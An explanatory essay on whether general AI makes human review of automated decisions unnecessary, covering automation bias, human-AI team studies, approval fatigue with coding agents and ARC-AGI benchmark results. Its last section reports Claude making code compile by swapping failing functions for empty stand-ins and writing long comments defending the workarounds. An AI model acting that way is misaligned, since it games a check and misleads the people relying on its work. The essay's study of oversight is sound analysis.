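# Would General AI Remove the Need for Humans in the Loop?

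## What is a human in the loop, and what is the person there to do?

A human in the loop is a person who must act or give approval before an automated decision takes effect. At a bank, for example, software may score a loan application and recommend refusal, but the refusal letter is sent only after a clerk signs it. A doctor who confirms what a diagnostic program found in a scan has the same role, as does an official who reviews an automated finding of welfare fraud. As the software improves, people reasonably ask what human approval is for, and whether a capable enough machine would make it pointless.

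Much depends on what the clerk is there to do. She may be catching plain errors, such as an income with a missing zero, or handling unusual cases, such as an applicant whose earnings fell last year because he was nursing a parent. She may be making a value judgment about how much risk the bank should take on someone who looks like a poor risk on paper but deserves a chance. She may be there to give the applicant reasons he can understand and dispute, or to take the blame. The bank may well never have decided which of these is her job.

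Lawmakers who require a human in the loop seldom specify what that person is there to do, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law already governs such arrangements. The study lists nine possible roles. A person can correct the system's errors, handle unusual cases, counter bias in the software, or take over when the system fails. A person can also justify decisions, be accountable for them, or protect the dignity of the people they affect. The remaining roles are to slow the process down, link the machine to its users, keep a job in existence, or merely serve as proof that somebody did something. One person often fills several roles at once, and several of the roles have little to do with accuracy. A regulator may want a person there even if it knows the system will perform worse.

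When a person's role is to improve accuracy, their review may make a large difference. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a program that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find fraud among claimants. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check. When they did not reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, without human involvement at any step. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of findings that a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the whole gap cannot be credited to the reviewers, and a 44 per cent error rate does little to recommend human review.

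### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *on* the loop when she watches an automated system and can step in, but the system acts without waiting for her approval. In the bank, the system would send refusals by itself while the clerk watched a screen and called back the ones that looked wrong. She is *out* of the loop, or off it, when the system processes applications and sends letters without anyone reviewing or overseeing its decisions. The difference shows if the clerk falls asleep. Nothing goes out if she is in the loop, everything goes out if she is on it, including mistakes she might have caught, and the results are the same as when she is awake if she is out of it.

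Many people use the term more loosely than this. Crootof and colleagues count anybody who can intervene in an individual decision as in the loop, including supervisors, whether or not that person does any good there. Other legal scholars exclude a clerk who merely rubber-stamps decisions, though automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) can lead even a conscientious clerk to do that. Business people use the phrase more broadly still. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), found it applied to people who give a chatbot its instructions, people who take back control when a program needs a password or a card number, and people who check the finished work. Because the phrase covers both customers who give instructions and people who check the work as a safeguard, it is very easy to promise that there will always be a human in the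 loop.

Whether a system has a human in the loop also depends on where one draws the loop. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If its task is moving the car to a requested floor, there has been no human in the loop since the operators went, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. Similarly, a bank that replaces its clerk with software still has managers who chose the data, set the cut-off score and decided to buy the software. Crootof and colleagues conclude that no machine is ever completely independent of people. That is true of every system they discuss, but the work they point to (designing the system, selecting its data, evaluating its results) is mostly thinking work, and there is no obvious reason why a machine that took over the clerk's thinking could not also take over the manager's.

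### Fitts's list and Bainbridge's ironies

The classic attempt to divide work between people and machines came out of American air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts (1951) and nine other psychologists listed what each did better. People were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding fast, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once.

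Many engineers later used the list to assign each task to whichever did it better, the person or the machine. Fitts and his group were more cautious, writing that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do". They also thought people were such poor monitors that machines should generally monitor people, rather than the reverse.

Some entries in the human column of the Fitts list have become less accurate. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defended the list as a good approximation, arguing that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people hand a task to a machine once the machine does it better. They conceded that machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning and that computers had overtaken people at chess and, under some conditions, at recognising faces. But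 they noted that the old promises of strong artificial intelligence had not come true, and that people still kept track of the bigger picture in highly automated systems. This defence would no longer hold if those promises were fulfilled.

Fitts had seen the difficulty himself. In a 1962 paper quoted by de Winter and Dodou, he reasoned that anyone who understands how a person performs a function has a mathematical model of it, and could presumably use the model to build a machine that does as well or better. If no machine can do the job, he thought, that shows only how little psychologists know. If he was right, no entry in the human column is permanent. Even if some human skills can never be described exactly, exact description has turned out to be unnecessary. Aguirre (2025) explains in *Keep the Future Human* that present AI systems learn to reach a goal without being told how, and that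 their makers often cannot say afterwards how they do it.

The list did not cover what happens to the person who gets the leftover tasks, but *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) does. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about the control rooms of process plants, where automatic systems run the plant and an operator stands by for trouble. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves the operator the tasks he couldn't work out how to automate. These tend to be the hard ones. The operator must notice that something has gone wrong, work out what, and take over.

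Bainbridge argues that automation makes the operator less able to take over. Control skills decay without use, so an expert who has been watching an automated process may now be a novice. He has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an operator who must act in seconds has no time to do so. He cannot be relied on to notice the problem either, because vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Similarly, a bank clerk who sees only the borderline files no longer gets the daily practice with ordinary ones that taught her to recognize a borderline case.

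A further difficulty has more to do with logic than with fatigue. If the computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, by what standard does the human monitor accept some and reject others? Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task".

Her argument concerns partial automation, and not all of it applies to more capable machines. The problem of leftover tasks shrinks as machines leave fewer of them to people, but monitoring becomes harder, because the further a machine's competence exceeds the monitor's, the less basis the monitor has for judging its work.

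### What general AI would add

A credit-scoring program does one thing, and the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, came into use because of that limitation. MIT Technology Review's *Google DeepMind wants to define what counts as artificial general intelligence* (2023) recounts that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the term for the title of a 2007 book. He wanted to distinguish programs such as IBM's chess player Deep Blue from imagined ones that would do many things well. Legg admits that he had no especially clear definition at the time.

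Several definitions of AGI have since been proposed. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described it in a February 2026 speech as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, including creativity and long-term planning (Hindustan Times, *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*). Legg now distinguishes minimal AGI, which handles the thinking tasks that most people typically perform, from full AGI, which would also handle exceptional ones, such as devising new scientific theories (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, 2025). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard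 and scores systems on ten abilities drawn from human intelligence testing. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that year, scored 57 per cent overall and zero for storing long-term memories.

The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that AGI has arrived because current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tests the claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It could not be settled under economic definitions because there was not enough evidence that the systems were replacing labour.

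For the clerk's purposes, general AI is best defined as AI that can do the full range of cognitive work that people do, including work it wasn't specifically built to do. OpenAI's economic definition comes close to settling by definition whether people remain necessary. A definition based on ability leaves that question open, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their measure does not directly predict automation.

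Generality matters because a narrow tool does only part of a job. The scoring program produces a number, but somebody still has to read the letter about the sick parent, telephone the employer, notice that two applications share a forged payslip and explain the refusal. Improving the score doesn't remove this work. A general system could also handle the letter, the call and the explanation, and could learn whatever new tasks replaced them. Aguirre argues that people are so hard to replace because they combine autonomy, breadth and competence, and that a machine combining all three at a high level could replace them entirely.

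*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a widely cited view from Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind that a general system must have abilities such as knowing when to ask a human for clarification. This keeps a small role for people, but the system's user can fill it by explaining what they want, so no worker is needed for that purpose.

### Four grounds for keeping a person

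An organisation may keep a person in automated work because the machine cannot do the task, because a person makes the work cheaper or better, because a rule requires a person, or because customers want one. All four reasons can apply to the same clerk, and progress in AI affects each of them differently.

The simplest reason to have a person in the loop is that the software can't do the task. If the clerk is there because the software cannot make sense of the letter about the sick parent, that reason disappears once software can read such letters as well as she does and the bank has good reason to believe it can.

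Cost can be a reason to keep a person in the loop. Bainbridge noted that some parts of a process are not worth automating, given the value of the product, and Fitts and his group supposed that for any fixed budget there is probably one mix of people and machines that works best. Better and cheaper AI changes that mix, often in favor of machines. But a person who is worse than the machine overall can still be worth keeping if she catches errors that it misses and those errors would cost more than her time.

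European law gives people a "right to obtain human intervention" in certain automated decisions, as Tech Policy Press notes, and that right stays in force however accurate the software becomes. Legislators might repeal such a rule once mistakes became rare if they had written it for fear of mistakes, but greater accuracy would be no reason to repeal it if they had written it because they think a person's fate should rest with another person.

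Like laws, customers' wishes can keep people in the loop, though they can change without being repealed. Bainbridge expected people to stay in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk ones without them. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI took part in them. Such preferences may fade with familiarity, but better software does not by itself change them.

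Axios suggested that the promise of humans in the loop might prove temporary as the gap between human and machine intelligence narrows. That seems right for people whom employers keep to do what machines cannot. It does not follow for a clerk who is there because the law requires one or because the applicant insists on seeing a person.

People who argue that humans will stay in the loop usually give more specific reasons than these, and three are common: abstraction, judgement and accountability. Abstraction means drawing a general idea from particular cases and applying it to new ones, or turning a vague aim into a precise task. It is close to what Fitts and his group meant by inductive reasoning. Judgement was also on their list, but they explained it largely as a matter of memory, of drawing on past experiences that resemble the present one, which a machine with a good enough memory might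 learn to do. In a fuller sense, judgement means deciding what matters, and how much, when facts and rules do not settle the answer, and it is less clear how a machine would show that it could do this. Accountability means being the party who must explain a decision and bear its consequences. The first two reasons are, at least on their face, claims about what machines cannot do, so a capable enough machine could refute them, whereas a machine could make every lending decision correctly without settling who should answer to the applicant.

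## Does a person who checks a machine improve its decisions?

An organisation may keep a person in automated work because it believes she improves the results, and many experiments have tested that belief. Typically, some participants do a task alone, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and others do it after seeing an AI system's answer. The experimenters also score the system by itself. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, with 370 comparisons between them.

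They expressed each result as Hedges' g so that they could pool tasks scored on different scales. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

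That is a demanding comparison. An organisation can choose the better performer only if it knows whether that is the person or the machine. Where the law forbids using the machine alone, the relevant figure is the gain over unaided people.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the system was better at the task alone. When people alone outperformed the system alone, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the system was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the review, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, as does the clerk who signs the bank's refusal letters. The loss of 0.54 is therefore the closest this research comes to a general estimate of how human review affects a better machine's decisions.

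The effect also differed between kinds of task, by too much to attribute to chance. Combining people and AI hurt performance in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). It seemed to help in creative tasks with open-ended answers (g = 0.19), but there were only 34 effect sizes for these tasks and the gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work divides more naturally, with a person supplying the idea and a machine filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

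Most of these experiments used older predictive programs. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, which writes text and code, and used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The agents drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. As in the 2024 review, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). The second result rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experimenters had scored the AI by itself, and results varied a great deal between experiments. Still, the two reviews agree, even though they cover different technology and share almost no papers. Both cover models older than those of late 2026, and if relative ability matters as much as the 2024 review suggests, better models weaken the case for having a person check them.

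*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy could be gained by combining human and machine answers. The study put questions about facts, science, long documents and deception to GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and to more than 420 people online. The model got 68.9 per cent right, while the people's majority answer was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so a method that always chose the right answer when either side had it would have scored about 78 per cent. Choosing between the two answers based on each side's confidence scored only 69.3 per cent. The participants were members of the public, and specialists would presumably have given more right answers, but there would still have been a need for a way to tell when to believe them over the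 model.

### Errors caught and errors added

A reviewer improves a machine's results only if she corrects more errors than she introduces by overturning right answers. Suppose the bank's clerk reviews 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, correcting half of the machine's errors and overturning one in twenty of its correct decisions. The table shows how her review changes the results of a machine that is right 70 per cent of the time and one that is right 98 per cent of the time.

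| | Weak machine | Strong machine |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 700 | 980 |
| Wrong before review | 300 | 20 |
| Errors she catches | 150 | 10 |
| Correct decisions she overturns | 35 | 49 |
| Right after review | 815 | 941 |

The clerk is equally skilled in both columns. Her checks add 115 correct decisions to the weak machine's total but subtract 39 from the strong machine's, because the strong machine makes few errors for her to catch and many correct decisions that she can wrongly change.

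More generally, let *a* be the share of the machine's decisions that are right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. Review helps only when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*, or equivalently when *a* is less than *c*/(*c* + *f*). For this clerk the limit is 0.5/0.55, or about 91 per cent. The same condition applies to a judge who departs from a computer's risk score.

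The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they seldom are. Her review of the strong machine's work saves the bank money, not counting the cost of her time, if each error she catches would have cost more than about five times as much as one of her own mistakes.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which human involvement made an AI system's decisions worse on one task and better on another. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI system that was right 73 per cent of the time. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, and with the system's help they reached 69 per cent, four points below the system alone. People alone classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy, and with the system's help they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than a machine at a task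 are also poor at judging when to trust it. This hypothesis is plausible, since recognising a wrong answer often takes the same knowledge as producing a right one. It should hold least well where an answer is much easier to check than to find.

### Automation bias and lost vigilance

The table also assumes that the clerk catches half of the errors whichever machine she works with. Automation bias makes that unlikely, because she learns to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. She may follow a bad recommendation, or do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes drivers who followed their satellite navigation into rivers and students in a simulated emergency who followed a robot away from the fire exits.

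Bainbridge's operators lost concentration in front of a quiet display. Researchers at Volvo Cars tested whether keeping people's eyes on the task would solve the problem. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, later analysed the 76 drivers from two of them in more detail. Each driver spent 30 minutes supervising a seemingly highly reliable self-driving car as it followed another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour. A safety driver in the back seat was actually controlling the car. The experimenters had told the drivers that the system had limits and that they might have to steer or brake, for example if there was an object in the lane. Drivers who looked away too much got reminders.

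Then the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a rubbish bag or a stationary dummy car about 60 metres ahead, roughly three seconds away. The automated car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road. Requiring some drivers to keep their hands on the wheel as well made no difference to how they responded. Of those who crashed, 95 per cent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they rated their trust afterwards, and a driver who had just hit a bag might well have explained it by saying that she had trusted the car. Victor and colleagues conclude that a supervising driver has to understand that she must act, and that looking at the threat is not enough. Software that checks whether a clerk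 has opened each file and scrolled to the end would likewise not detect whether the clerk understood that she had to act.

People have more time to think when they read a chatbot's answer than they do in three seconds on a test track. But *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found that they often accept such answers with little scrutiny, which the paper calls "cognitive surrender". Its three experiments, with 1,372 people at the Wharton School in Philadelphia and online, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

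In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8 per cent right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right on puzzles where it was correct and 31.5 per cent where it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles and, when they did, followed its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. They were also more confident than people working alone (77 against 65 on a scale of 100), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

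These participants were solving puzzles with optional help, and nobody had assigned them to check anything. Most chatbots are also right more often than this one, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Still, their figures allow a rough estimate of how good these people would be as reviewers. The participants rejected 20.2 per cent of the wrong answers they saw and 7.3 per cent of the right ones. Reviewers with those rates could improve only a machine that was right less than about 73 per cent of the time, even if every rejection of a wrong answer led to the right one.

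Long use may weaken a person's ability to check the machine. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports the author's own experiments, in which people given direct answers, rather than help thinking a problem through, relied on the system more over time. When it later went wrong, they were less able to spot even obvious errors. Shaw and Nave also point to studies of AI-assisted endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to the software became worse at diagnosis without it.

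### Approval requests from AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by itself, such as by running commands and editing files on a user's computer. Many agents ask the user for permission before a step that might do damage, which puts the user in the loop in the strict sense.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this arrangement weakens the user's ability to oversee the agent. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They accept that somebody has to watch an agent as it runs, because agents can take damaging and irreversible actions, nobody can test in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, and a check of the finished work may come too late. But the user also has her own work to do, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster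 than she can read them. She gets request after request, nearly all of them harmless, and stops paying close attention to what she approves, which engineers call approval fatigue. Like Bainbridge's operators, she also loses the skill she would need to recognise a bad step.

Developers often use people's approval in training as a sign that a model has done well. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may push agents towards plans that look simple and summaries that sound confident, which would make the next user's review even weaker. They do not claim to have observed this whole loop.

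The evidence for fatigue is better. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably safe. But in a test described on the website Hyrax, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The share they blocked fell from roughly 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its performance did not decline.

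A classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so the catch rate alone can't show how well a classifier works. But Anthropic says its automatic mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents run longer without stopping. Even so, a person who misses 19 in 20 dangerous commands late in a session provides little protection.

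Some weak review results from the way agents ask for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 the request did not give users the information they needed. For example, a user who approves a request to run an ordinary-looking setup script also authorises whatever code the script contains.

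Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions within a plan already under way. Anthropic's usage data give the objection some support. According to the copy of the company's study in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupt Claude Code in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent, although experienced users also approve more actions automatically. Experienced users seem to be moving from in the loop to on the loop, and focusing their attention where they think it is needed. The data do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

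### Can better design help?

Much of this evidence comes from arrangements in which human review was likely to fail. Mitchell and colleagues want to redesign the reviewer's job, partly by having her record her own decision before she sees the machine's, so that its answer cannot anchor hers. The bank could hide the software's score until the clerk had written down her view of the file. It would help more if she also had information that the software lacked, perhaps from a phone call to the applicant. But when she and the software disagree, somebody has to work out which is right. The participants in the experiment by Xu and colleagues answered independently and often made different mistakes from the model's. Combining their answers with the model's still brought almost no improvement, partly because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

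Explanations from the machine are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis but were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 one. A Stanford analysis cited by Spatola may explain the inconsistency. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to make the effort.

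Designers can also ask for approval less often and make each request matter more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what an agent can damage, cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84 per cent. Other systems ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of every step. People seem to engage more with plans. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests, although some may reject a plan because they have changed their minds and not because they have read it carefully. The agent may also not stick to the plan the user approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

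Airlines have dealt with the loss of skill for decades. They train pilots in how the automation works and how it fails, and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally, as The Straits Times notes. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. The Volvo experiments suggest that people also need experience handling failures, since some drivers crashed even though most had classroom training about the system's limits.

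Rewarding people for disagreeing when the machine is wrong has the clearest experimental support. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42.3 per cent of them, compared with 20.0 per cent among participants without rewards or feedback. They also rejected fewer of its right answers (7.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. By the formula above, reviewers without rewards or feedback could improve a machine's decisions only if it was right less than about 62 per cent of the time. With rewards and feedback, that limit rises to about 84 per cent.

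Those conditions are hard to reproduce at work, because an employer can reward correct decisions only if it finds out which ones were correct. The bank may learn years later that a borrower defaulted, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the machine's output, so that the employer can measure how many the reviewer catches and the reviewer gets prompt feedback. They would also remove targets for volume and keep people who gain from an approval from granting it. Some of these measures make the work slower and less pleasant, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

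With better design, human review can improve more accurate machines, but the reviewer of a very accurate machine must rarely overturn a correct decision. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time and she catches half of its errors, she must wrongly overturn no more than about one in 200 of its correct decisions to improve it. An organisation can ease that requirement by sending her only the cases the machine is likely to get wrong. Xu and colleagues tried this with the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model got 37.7 per cent of these right, and people alone got 28.4 per cent. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, they got 38.3 per cent right, barely better than the model. They improved mainly by adopting its correct suggestions, and showed no significant improvement where its suggestions were wrong.

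Giving the person and the machine different parts of the job may work better than having one check the other. At the bank, the clerk might phone applicants to find out what had happened to their earnings, and the software would use what she learned to decide. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 review divided the work, too few to show a reliable benefit. In the 2026 review, combinations that divided the work did better than those that did not, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

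## Can general AI handle abstraction without people?

Abstraction involves two abilities that need separate tests, inferring rules from examples and making vague aims precise. A bank clerk infers a rule if she works out from three old files how her manager treats applicants who stopped work to nurse a relative. She makes a vague aim precise if her manager tells her to lend more to people who deserve it and she decides what that means for each file. Machines have recently become very good at inferring rules, but they are less consistent at making vague aims precise.

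### Inferring a rule from a few examples

The best-known tests of rule inference are the ARC-AGI puzzles (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus). The researcher François Chollet devised them, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second.

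An abstraction puzzle might give the solver three example pairs. In the first, an empty blue square and a red dot become a square filled with red. In the second, an empty blue rectangle and a green dot become a rectangle filled with green, so the rule might be to fill the shape with the colour of the dot. The third pair has two shapes and two dots, and each shape takes the colour of the nearest dot, so the solver has to refine the rule. The test grid has three shapes, one of them L-shaped, and four dots. The examples had no L-shapes or spare dots, and the solver has to see that neither changes the rule.

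Memorizing puzzles helps little, because the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle and ARC Prize does not publish the puzzles it uses for official scores. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two to ten members of the public, without training, tried each puzzle considered for the second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two people solved. At least some ordinary people can therefore solve each puzzle, though one person may not be able to solve them all.

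The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions or stated goal. Inferring the rules is more demanding here because the player has to find its own examples. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) describes how Astra played it in a setup that let the model write and run its own code. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

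Scores on both tests rose from near zero to near the maximum within about eighteen months. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025 (Chollet et al., *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The best commercial model reached 37.6 per cent by that December (ARC Prize, 2025), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026 (ARC Prize, *Results*). Open-source systems that can run offline have also scored highly, so the ability does not depend on the largest commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent with such systems in that year's competition. The winner scored 91.25 per cent, up from 24 per cent for the previous year's winner.

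Models improved faster on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the strongest models scored under 1 per cent when the benchmark launched in March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1 per cent in tests described in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on that setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

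The two setups differ mainly in memory. On the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while on the adapted one it keeps its reasoning from move to move and condenses older material when the conversation grows long. ARC Prize tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra on both at six levels of reasoning effort, and it scored from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent on the adapted one. Much of the shortfall on the standard setup therefore seems to come from poor note-keeping rather than failure to find the rules. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with notes alone. But a person playing the game remembers her last move without writing it down, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people.

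On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer moves than people did. ARC Prize had tested the games on about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Astra used fewer on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. However, the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. The same money would have bought more than 1,000 human attempts. Anyone who needed such games solved might still hire people, but only because they were cheaper.

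ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it notes that the games have a narrow format, fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals. A solver can also assume, as people at work seldom can, that a rule exists, that it can work out the rule from what it sees, and that somebody has already done so. The clerk with three old files can't assume any of this. Her manager may have decided them inconsistently, in which case she should conclude that there was no rule. Keeping the test puzzles hidden does not stop developers from training models on thousands of similar ones, so high scores may partly reflect practice with the format. And a mistake in a game only wastes a few moves, whereas a driverless car that misreads a closed lane or a police officer's signal may hurt somebody.

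These are good reasons to doubt that machines infer rules as well as people do in every setting. They do not support the older, stronger claim that machines cannot infer unfamiliar rules from a few examples at all, which the scores have shown to be false.

### Turning a vague aim into a precise task

Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover the goal of each game, but a designer has already set that goal, and the game moves to the next level when they reach it. At work, the person giving instructions may not have a precise goal in mind.

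*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in unusual detail how one engineer used AI to get from a vague aim to a finished product. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and was tired of its crashes and memory leaks. He had written it in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves when they have finished with it. Forgetting to release memory causes a leak, and releasing it twice can cause a crash. The language Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many crash-causing mistakes before the program runs.

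Sumner considered stricter coding rules and a move to C++ before he settled on Rust. He then answered what he regarded as the only two big questions, deciding to translate all 535,496 lines at once instead of piece by piece and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Claude also made a table of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

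Claude wrote the code. For each file, one copy of Claude translated it, two others checked for faults, and another corrected them. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once. Sumner watched the output, and when something went wrong he changed the instructions instead of the code. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner, whose company Anthropic had bought in 2025, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

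One problem was a misunderstanding. Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, and meant that Claude should fix the errors that stopped them from compiling. Claude instead replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled, and wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem disappeared within hours.

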